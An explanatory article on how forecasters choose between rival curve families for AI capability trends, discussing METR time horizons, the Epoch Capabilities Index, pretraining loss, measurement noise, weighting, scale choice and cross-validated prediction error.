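# Choosing between rival curves for AI capability trends by cross-validated prediction error

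## What does it mean to choose between two curves for AI progress?

Much AI forecasting relies on curve fitting. A forecaster plots a measure of what AI models can do against their release dates, or against the computing power used to train them, fits a formula to the points, and uses the formula to predict future values. The choice of formula matters because an exponential and an S-shaped curve can fit the same points about equally well and still give very different forecasts for ten years ahead.

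Statisticians call such a formula a functional form when its parameters have not yet been given values. For example, a power law is a functional form, and a power law with exponent 0.05 is one curve from that family. To choose between forms, forecasters commonly hold back some of the data, fit each form to the rest, and prefer the form that predicts the held-back points more accurately. Cross-validation repeats this over many splits of the data. Forecasting requires extrapolation, which means predicting outside the range of dates or compute that the data cover, and the form that predicts best inside that range (interpolation) may not predict best outside it.

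### The measures

The simplest measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The score is a percentage, so it has a ceiling at or near 100% and often a floor above zero (25% for guessing on four-option multiple choice). A curve that grows without limit therefore can't describe it for long. On most benchmarks, the best models get nearly everything right within months or years, and the score no longer distinguishes between them.

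Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They supposed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope. The function $\sigma$, the logistic or sigmoid function, rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, applies the same method with different units: it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026,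 has 162.

The zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores. It therefore makes no sense to ask when the ECI will double. A curve for the ECI also needs a free additive constant, or the answer will depend on the choice of zero.

A time horizon has more natural units. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, ran each AI model about eight times on each task, and fitted a two-parameter logistic curve for each model:

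$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big((\log h-\log t_{\text{task}})\cdot\beta\big).$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t_{\text{task}}=h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, as the definition of $h$ requires. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of February 2025, the estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the estimated 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. These estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 1 (in natural logarithms), which gives the model roughly an 11% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the task set limits how long a horizon can be measured reliably. On its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours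 are unreliable.

Pretraining loss is a more basic quantity. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss on them is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

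Companies used to keep these numbers private. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a loss curve for Anthropic's models in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This is a large omission. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a forecaster finds a near-plateau or a steep climb in the same company's models, even before comparing curves.

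Choosing a curve also means choosing its horizontal axis. OpenAI's chart uses dates, but Raschka would have preferred training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A curve of loss against compute, model size or quantity of data is called a scaling law, and researchers can produce more points for one at any time by training small models. A trend over dates combines the effects of bigger budgets, better algorithms and everything else that changed over the period, and researchers have to wait for new points. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found that studies differ in the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method, and that each of these can change the conclusion.

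### The rival curves

Write $L$ for loss, $H$ for time horizon, $y$ for any measure, $x$ for training compute and $t$ for years since some starting date. The standard form for a scaling law is the **power law**,

$$L=A\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

$A$ is the loss at one unit of compute and $\alpha$ governs how fast the loss falls. With $\alpha=0.05$, every tenfold increase in compute takes about 11% off. With logarithmic scales on both axes the curve is a straight line. It implies that more compute always helps, at an ever steeper price, and that the loss heads for zero. A loss of zero would mean perfect foresight of every next token, which ordinary text does not permit, and so many researchers fit a **power law with a floor**:

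$$L=E+A\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Now the 11% comes off the gap above $E$ only, and past some point further spending buys almost no reduction. (The name has a second use. In trends over time, "power law" can mean a rising curve such as $y=a+b(t+t_0)^p$ with $p$ above 1, which gains speed for ever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.)

For time horizons the usual choice is the **exponential**,

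$$H=H_0\,e^{kt},$$

with $H_0$ the horizon at the starting date and $k$ the growth rate. The doubling time is $\ln 2/k$ and never changes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which amounts to the same thing, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, and the formula contains nothing that would ever stop it.

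The **logistic curve** does contain such a thing:

$$H=\frac{K}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}.$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the steepness, and $t_m$ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and climbs fastest. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted this curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. On that curve the horizon can never exceed twice its value on that day, whereas an exponential has no ceiling. The ECI and the time horizon also use an S-shaped curve, but there it describes how one model's success depends on difficulty, while here it describes how the best models change over the years. Horizons calculated from a logistic fit to each model can therefore still grow exponentially from model to model.

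At the other extreme is the **hyperbola**,

$$y=a+\frac{b}{t_s-t},$$

which goes to infinity at the finite date $t_s$, its singularity. The constant $a$ shifts the curve up or down and $b$ sets its size. With $a=0$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: eight years from $t_s$ the next doubling takes four years, then two, then one. No real measurement becomes infinite, so the most a forecaster can take from a fitted $t_s$ is a date by which the formula must have failed.

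Finally there is the **two-segment line**,

$$y=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau),$$

which has slope $b$ up to a break at date $\tau$ and slope $b+c$ afterwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted one to OpenAI's loss data. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it. Epoch AI found a break in the best ECI score at April 2024, with growth 90% faster from then on. The form implies that the newest slope will continue indefinitely. It has room for one surprise, in the past, and none in the future.

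The name of a curve depends on what is on the vertical axis. An exponential in the time horizon is a straight line in its logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight forms, uses the logarithm, so its "exponential" for METR's data is a double exponential in hours, and its "global linear" trend is METR's ordinary exponential. The ECI has a similar link to the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well with a straight line ($R^2=0.85$), with a reported fit of $h=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$. Steady progress of 0.55 capability units a year, their estimate for the frontier, then corresponds to horizons growing more than sevenfold each year. Linear progress on the capability scale and exponential growth in the horizon may therefore describe the same trend.

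### How the families are related

Two models are **nested** if one family contains the other as a special case. The power law with a floor becomes the plain power law when $E=0$, and the two-segment line becomes a single straight line when $c=0$. The larger family can never fit worse on the data used for fitting, because it includes every curve in the smaller one, so a closer fit to that data is no evidence in its favour.

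Two models are **nonnested** if neither family of curves contains the other. The exponentials $H_0e^{kt}$ and the hyperbolas $b/(t_s-t)$, with all constants positive, are nonnested because they have no curve in common. On a logarithmic scale, every exponential is a straight line, while every hyperbola bends upward at every date.

**Overlapping** models are nonnested models that share some curves. The two-segment line and the quadratic $y=a+bt+ct^2$, which is also on Epoch AI's list, are an example. Neither contains the other, because the two-segment line has a corner and the quadratic bends smoothly, but both become a straight line when $c=0$. If progress is a straight line, both fits will approach that line as data accumulate, leaving no difference to detect.

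The logistic and the exponential look like flat opposites, one with a ceiling and one without. They are close relatives. Choose the midpoint of the logistic so that its early part follows $H_0e^{kt}$, which means $t_m=\tfrac1k\ln(K/H_0)$, and substitute:

$$H=\frac{K}{1+(K/H_0)\,e^{-kt}}=\frac{H_0\,e^{kt}}{1+H_0\,e^{kt}/K}.$$

As the ceiling $K$ goes to infinity with $H_0$ and $k$ fixed, the denominator goes to 1 and the logistic becomes an exponential. When the exponential is at 1% of the ceiling, the logistic is about 1% below the exponential. The gap is 9% when the exponential is at 10% of the ceiling, and reaches half only when the exponential reaches the ceiling. With the measurement errors usual for time horizons, early data cannot distinguish the two curves.

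The hyperbola is similarly connected to the exponential if its denominator is raised to an adjustable power. The curve $H_0(1-kt/q)^{-q}$ has its singularity at $t=q/k$. As $q$ grows, the singularity recedes and the curve tends to $H_0e^{kt}$. The exponential is therefore a limiting case of both the logistic and the hyperbola, so data that look exponential do not rule out a logistic with a distant ceiling or a hyperbola with a distant singularity.

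METR calls the logistic a poor fit to its horizons because growth shows no sign of slowing, and adds that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. METR is right about the ceilings, but "poor fit" cannot be right, at least if the logistic and the exponential are fitted to the same data and judged by the same criterion. A logistic with a high enough ceiling can match any exponential over the range of the data as closely as one likes. The logistic fits such data fine, but the data barely constrain its ceiling, which is its most interesting parameter.

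### Wrong models and their best members

A model is **misspecified** if its family does not contain the process that generated the data. This is surely the normal case for AI trends. Epoch AI lists several changes that occurred within a few months around the arrival of reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer): more computing at the time of use, heavier reinforcement learning, and the written-out reasoning itself. A smooth function of date does not include these events, so at best it can approximate their result.

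"Close" needs a definition. Suppose the true average value of the measure at $t$ is $g(t)$, and the family offers curves $f(t;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The **best-fitting member** is the curve whose parameters minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(t)\,\big(g(t)-f(t;\theta)\big)^2\,\big],$$

the average squared distance from the truth, with weights $w(t)$ that say how much each observation counts. Least-squares fitting with those weights homes in on this curve as data pile up, whether or not the family is correct. (Statisticians speak of the pseudo-true parameter.)

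A wrong family therefore still has a definite best curve, but that curve depends on the forecaster's choices, including the range of dates. Suppose the true curve is $g(t)=t^2$ and the family is straight lines. The best line has slope 1 over the first year, from $t=0$ to $t=1$, and slope 3 over the second. The difference is not an estimation error, since more data from either year would only confirm that year's slope. Something similar may be happening in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, but about three months when they used only models from 2024. With so few models, noise could account for part of the gap, but a single exponential fitted to a process that isn't exponential would also give different doubling times over different periods.

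The scale on which error is measured matters as much. Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for a one-minute horizon as for a four-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted their single logistic curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% miss is six seconds for a one-minute horizon and 24 minutes for a four-hour one, so the long horizons of recent models almost entirely determine the fit. The two teams would therefore have been looking for different curves even if they had used the same functional form.

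### Truth and prediction

The usual yardstick for a forecast is the **squared prediction error**. If a curve, fitted without observation $i$, gives $\hat y_i$ and the measured value turns out to be $y_i$, the error is

$$(y_i-\hat y_i)^2.$$

If a curve forecasts an ECI score of 155 for a model that scores 158, its squared prediction error is 9. Averaging such errors lets us rank any two curves. For a stated measure and set of dates, we can therefore nearly always say which curve predicts better, even though both may well be wrong.

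A false form can predict better than the true one. Suppose a forecaster already knows the old ECI trend, and reasoning models sit 0.4 points above it. Individual scores scatter around their true level with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 15 reasoning models are available. A forecaster who ignores the jump has an expected squared error of $2^2+0.4^2=4.16$ on the next model. One who uses the true form must estimate the jump by averaging 15 noisy scores. That estimate has a variance of $4/15\approx0.27$, which raises the expected squared error to about 4.27. The true form would predict better only if the jump were bigger than about half a point, or if there were enough additional models to estimate it from. When data are scarce, the error from estimating an extra parameter can outweigh the benefit of including it, even if the parameter describes something real.

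Published comparisons of curves serve different purposes. Epoch AI tests how well its eight forms predict by scoring them on later data that was not used to fit them. Ge and colleagues say they use the logistic curve to locate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately, and they judge the fit on the same 15 models used to produce it. They are asking about the curve's shape, specifically whether growth in the horizon has already begun to slow. A low prediction error would not settle that, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling gives almost the same predictions as an exponential, even though the logistic later levels off and the exponential keeps rising.

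## What does uneven noise do to the comparison?

Every point on an AI trend chart is an estimate, and some are much more precise than others. Statisticians call random error **heteroscedastic noise** when its variance differs between observations. Some of the problems it causes have a standard fix. The rest arise when the functional form is wrong, because weighting the data differently can then reverse the ranking of two curves.

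### Where the noise comes from

Take a benchmark score first. If a model answers each of $n$ questions correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

On 500 questions, sampling noise gives a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for a model scoring 50% and 1.0 for a model scoring 95%. Analysts often convert a score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because this turns a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% into a straight line. The conversion also reverses which score is more precise. On the log-odds scale, the variance with $n$ questions is roughly $1/(np(1-p))$, so the standard deviation is 0.09 at 50% and 0.21 at 95%.

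Time horizons come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, and those attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this in METR's data. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, with independent runs, all of a model's attempts at a task should agree about 60% of the time. They agree 83% of the time. Similarly, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks and fails every time on another third. When runs on the same task have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

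$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With six runs and $\rho=0.5$, this is 3.5 times the simple binomial figure. Rerunning a task therefore adds little precision, which depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

Long tasks are scarce in METR's original suite. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models' horizons moved through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but failed all six of the two- to four-hour tasks, which pulled its estimated horizon down to 59 minutes.

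Small differences in score become large differences in horizon. A commenter on shash42's post pointed out that GPT-5 scored about 70% on METR's tasks overall and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice as long. Counting each of 170 tasks once, a score of 75% has a standard error of 3.3 points. If five points correspond to one doubling, two standard errors correspond to a factor of about 2.5. This rough figure is close to what METR finds. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) puts its usual error bars at a factor of about 2 in each direction, and wider for the newest models. For Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That is a factor of 2.7 down and 4.2 up. The interval is wider on the upper side because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that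 would show the limit of the model's ability.

This pattern is specific to METR's task suite. On a different benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, with an interval of less than a factor of 2 in each direction. GPT-4, an older model, has a proportionally wider interval there, from 4 to 51 minutes around an estimate of 24 minutes.

Errors in different models' horizons are also correlated. If the tasks in a suite happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues, in the later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon. That is reasonable if the error is the same for short and long tasks, but it may not be. When METR (2026) moved to an enlarged suite in January, its horizon estimates fell by 35% and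 57% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

### Errors in the length of the tasks

A task's official length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) measured the scatter of individual times using tasks that several people had completed, and the error in estimates using tasks that had both an estimate and a human time. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

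METR modelled these errors as multiplicative and lognormal. The standard deviation of the error's natural logarithm is $0.78/\sqrt n$ for a task with $n$ successful human attempts and 1.05 for a task whose time was estimated. Three successful attempts would narrow the 80% range to a factor of about 1.8. The error on estimated tasks does not shrink in this way, and those tasks are concentrated among the longest. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

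More runs will not average this noise away, because it sits on the horizontal axis of the success curve. It also has a direction. Some of the tasks listed as longest are there only because someone overestimated them, and a model that solves them gets credit for hours of work that a person would not have needed. METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds artificial noise to the task lengths, records how the estimated horizon $\hat h$ responds, and extends the relation backwards to zero noise. METR fitted

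$$\frac{\hat h(\lambda)}{\hat h(0)}=e^{b\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already present. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives the noise-free estimate.

The correction cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Under the same fit, adding the existing amount of noise a second time would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average. But the effect ranged from none to a 150% increase across the simulated datasets, and METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anything from 0% to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. So this noise may raise only the most recent part of the trend, where an exponential and a faster-than-exponential curve differ most.

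### What weights and robust standard errors repair

Suppose first that the functional form is correct. Each observation is $y_i=f(t_i;\theta)+\varepsilon_i$, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors with every observation counting equally. **Weighted least squares** minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(y_i-f(t_i;\theta)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

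so that a noisy observation counts for less. Both methods home in on the true curve as data accumulate. The weighted one gets there faster.

For example, five models might be released a year apart, with horizons measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2). The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for the first four models and 1.5 for the newest. If the true trend is a straight line, the ordinary least squares estimate of its slope has a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings a year. Weighted least squares reduces this to 0.21. The unweighted fit would need about 2.4 times as much data to match that precision.

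Ordinary least squares also misjudges its own precision here. The usual formula for the standard error assumes one common variance, and in this example it typically gives about 0.23 when the correct figure is 0.32. The formula spreads the newest model's large error over all five points, although a point at the end of a line has more pull on the slope than one in the middle. **Robust standard errors** fix this by using each point's own residual $e_i$ (the gap between the point and the fitted line):

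$$\widehat{\text{SE}}^2=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2\,e_i^2}{\big(\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2\big)^2}.$$

With enough data, this formula gives the right answer whatever the pattern of variances, but five points are too few. In the example it gives about 0.18, which is worse than the ordinary formula's estimate, because an outlying point at the end pulls the line towards itself and so leaves a small residual. Small-sample versions of the formula compensate by enlarging the residuals of such points. A trend fitted to 15 frontier models probably needs one of these versions.

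### What they do not repair

Now suppose the form is wrong, as in the earlier example of straight lines approximating $t^2$, this time observed at $t=0$, 1 and 2. With equal weights, the best-fitting line has slope 2. If the third observation has three times the standard deviation of the others, weighted least squares gives it one ninth the weight of each of the others, and the best-fitting line has slope 1.43. Sampling error does not cause this difference. Robust standard errors would give a valid interval around 2 for the first fit and around 1.43 for the second, but neither interval helps a forecaster decide which slope to use.

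Something like this happens in METR's horizon estimates. METR fits its logistic success curves by maximum likelihood, which penalises a failure by $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of success. The penalty is 0.69 when the curve predicts a 50% chance and 6.9 when it predicts 99.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the large penalties for these failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered performance was strictly better. These penalties are efficient if success follows a logistic curve, but it apparently doesn't, so they let tasks of a few seconds influence an estimate meant to describe tasks of many hours.

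Nguyen and Fithian describe choosing weights as choosing which prediction problems to average over. They scored their success curves with equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family of similar tasks, and a compromise between the two. Their curves scored better than a logistic baseline under all three weightings.

The same check can be applied to trends. Kwa and colleagues found that weighted least squares gave much the same straight line as their ordinary fit. If the trend were far from straight, the two fits should have differed, as the slopes of 2 and 1.43 did. Their agreement mildly supports a straight line in logarithms up to early 2025, though with 12 frontier models and wide error bars, the check could easily have missed a moderate bend. Both fits used logarithms, so the check doesn't cover the choice of scale.

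### Minutes or doublings

Suppose that four successive models have horizons of 10, 40, 160 and 640 minutes, and that two curves make the predictions below.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Summed squared error, minutes | Summed squared error, log base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | | |
| Curve A | 10 | 40 | 160 | 512 | 16,384 | 0.10 |
| Curve B | 30 | 80 | 200 | 640 | 3,600 | 3.62 |

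Curve A is exact for three models and 20% too low for the fourth, so its squared error in minutes is $128^2=16{,}384$. Curve B is exact for the fourth model, but it predicts three times the first horizon and twice the second, and misses the third by 40 minutes. Its squared errors add up to $20^2+40^2+40^2=3{,}600$, less than a quarter of curve A's. In logarithms to base 2, curve B's errors are 1.58, 1 and 0.32 doublings and curve A's single error is 0.32, so curve B's total squared error is 35 times curve A's.

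Changing the scale is much like changing the weights. If we keep the errors in minutes but divide each one by the observed horizon before squaring, curve A scores 0.04 and curve B scores 5.06, so curve A has the lower error, as it does when we use logarithms.

Which scale to use depends partly on the noise. If every horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling (roughly METR's 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way), curve A's one miss is about 0.6 standard deviations and could easily be chance, while curve B misses the first model by more than three. If every horizon instead had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, curve A's miss would be 2.1 standard deviations and harder to attribute to chance, while none of curve B's misses would exceed 0.7. METR's error bars look much more like a constant fraction of a doubling than a constant number of minutes. A forecaster who cares only about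 the latest models might still measure error in minutes, but the comparison would then depend on one or two of the least certain points on the chart.

Logarithms also have a problem, because equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from METR's data how difficulty rises with task length and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, a forecaster can still ask which curve best predicts METR's horizon in minutes or in doublings, but whether capability itself grows exponentially would have no definite answer.

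### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

The best-known comparison across scales is in a paper that Ge and colleagues posted in February 2026. They fitted a three-parameter logistic curve, or sigmoid, in raw time to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They then used the same mean squared error to score METR's two-parameter exponential, which METR had fitted in logarithms. The sigmoid's error was 27.37 and the exponential's was 339.93. In their view, the sigmoid had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025.

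The gap between the sigmoid's error of 27.37 and the exponential's 339.93 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The sigmoid had a built-in advantage because it had an extra parameter and its fit minimised the same error measure used to score both curves. The errors are also modest. If they are in squared minutes, as the horizon lengths suggest, the typical miss is 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. The exponential's squared errors total about 5,100, all of which could come from a single miss of 71 minutes on one recent model. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, and a factor of 2 either way puts it between 1 hour 9 minutes and 4 hours 34 minutes.

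The same paper contains a second model, and its results show how much the method of fitting matters. It treats the horizon as a product of base ability and a boost from reasoning,

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big),$$

where $d$ is the release date and the boost applies only to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and splines (flexible piecewise polynomials) for $b$ and $r$, and fitted each version to the probability of success on METR's tasks. On the horizon scale, the errors were 203.69 with sigmoids, 511.80 with splines and 2,874.67 with exponentials. But when $\gamma_2$ shrinks to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's plain exponential, so if both had been fitted to minimise this error it could not have done worse than 339.93. Its error is more than eight times as large. In the same way, the sigmoid version contains the plain sigmoid as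 a limiting case and has over seven times its error. Differences of this size come from what each fit was trying to minimise (and from the authors' prior assumptions about the parameters), so the ranking of the five errors is not a ranking of functional forms.

Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the plain curves "not directly comparable", and the wider comparison unfair, because the fits optimise different losses. They also acknowledge the in-sample scoring, their models' extra parameters and the unvalidated assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative. Their complaint about METR is weaker. They say METR had fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future, but Kwa and colleagues report no such date in the appendix on curve fits in the later version of their paper.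 They call predicting a plateau "essentially impossible" there without signs of levelling off.

Moss compares the curves more fairly by fitting four trend shapes directly to the task results, with the same likelihood for each. A saturating curve described the data about as well as a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon. Moss warns that the forecast intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

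### The plateau and later models

The sigmoid did predict a ceiling that later models could test. Ge and colleagues don't state it, but it is twice the curve's height at the inflection. The average squared error over 15 models is 27.37, so the curve cannot have missed any one of them by more than 20 minutes. It was therefore no higher than 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the inflection, so the curve was lower at the inflection, and the ceiling must be below about five and a quarter hours.

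METR published its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model is not among the 15. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, and its horizon is now estimated at about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a direct reply from May 2026, puts the paper at the top of a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early, above official projections of birth rates and solar power. Its evidence is a chart on which the next model misses the fitted curve.

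That reply is probably right about the plateau, but measurement error makes the case less clear than a single charted point suggests. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite, which had already raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives up to eight hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of twelve hours is well above that, but the SIMEX-corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is slightly below eight. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, in the same update, its warning about horizons above 16 hours. This suggests that the model's horizon is near or above 16 hours, which would be hard to reconcile with an eight-hour ceiling.

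The conference version of the paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), has a more confident title than the preprint and still puts the inflection in the past. The product model, which dated the inflection in base ability to November 2024 and the one in reasoning to June 2026, is harder to judge. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, but METR's chart ended in May, so the horizons on it cannot distinguish the two forecasts. The later models also do not rule out a logistic with a later inflection and a higher ceiling.

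## What does a cross-validated error measure?

Cross-validation removes one advantage that Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had, because it scores each prediction on an observation not used in the fit. But the score is an average, and a forecaster needs to know which observations and fits went into it.

### The procedure

In **K-fold cross-validation**, a forecaster with $n$ observations takes four steps:

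1. Divide the observations at random into $K$ groups, called folds, of about equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the curve to all the others.
3. Predict the observations in the fold and record the squared errors.
4. Do the same for every other fold, then average all $n$ squared errors.

In symbols, if $k(i)$ is the fold that contains observation $i$ and $\hat y_i^{[-k(i)]}$ is the prediction from the fit without that fold, the cross-validated error is

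$$\text{CV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\hat y_i^{[-k(i)]}\big)^2.$$

With 15 AI models and $K=5$, each of the five fits uses 12 models and predicts the other three. **Leave-one-out** is the extreme case $K=n$, where each fit uses 14 models and predicts the other one. Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* that no formal rule fixes $K$. Most people use 5 or 10.

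To compare two curves, the forecaster uses the same folds for both and subtracts one average error from the other. Jiang, Jiang and Wang (2022) set up the comparison this way in *Nonnested model selection based on empirical likelihood*. They warn that one average may be smaller only by chance, so they build a formal test.

### A shortcut for straight lines

Leave-one-out seems to require $n$ separate fits. For curves that are linear in their parameters, such as a straight line, a quadratic or a two-segment line whose break date is fixed in advance, one fit is enough. The shortcut uses the **leverage** $h_i$ of each observation, which is the amount by which the fitted value at $i$ moves when $y_i$ moves by one unit. For a straight line,

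$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(t_i-\bar t)^2}{\sum_j(t_j-\bar t)^2}.$$

If $e_i$ is the ordinary residual from the fit to all the data, the leave-one-out error is

$$y_i-\hat y_i^{[-i]}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

To see why, suppose we fit the line without observation $i$, then put the observation back exactly on that line. Refitting to all $n$ points changes nothing, because the extra point adds no error. If we then move the observation to its real value $y_i$, the fitted value changes by $h_i(y_i-\hat y_i^{[-i]})$, by the definition of leverage. The remaining gap between $y_i$ and the fitted value, $e_i$, is therefore $(1-h_i)$ times the leave-one-out error. Ing, in *Cross Validation, Monte Carlo Cross Validation, and Accumulated Prediction Errors*, proves a matrix version that covers held-out groups of any size.

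For 15 equally spaced points, leverage is about 0.24 at the two ends and 0.07 in the middle. Suppose a line fitted to 15 ECI scores misses the newest model by 2 points. A line fitted without that model would have missed it by 2.64. A 2-point miss in the middle of the chart would grow only to 2.14. Logistic curves and hyperbolas with a free singularity have no such exact shortcut, but refitting them 15 times takes little computing time.

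### Mostly interpolation

Of those 15 points, 13 have neighbours on both sides when they are left out, so predicting them is interpolation. Predicting the first or last point is extrapolation, but only by one interval, and only the last point tests it in the direction a forecaster cares about.

The two ends also contribute little to the average. If the true trend is a straight line and every observation has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared leave-one-out error is $\sigma^2/(1-h_i)$, which is $1.32\sigma^2$ at the ends and $1.07\sigma^2$ in the middle. The newest model contributes less than 8% of the expected total. A curve could therefore be noticeably worse than its rival at predicting the next model and still have the lower average error because it predicts the 14 earlier models better.

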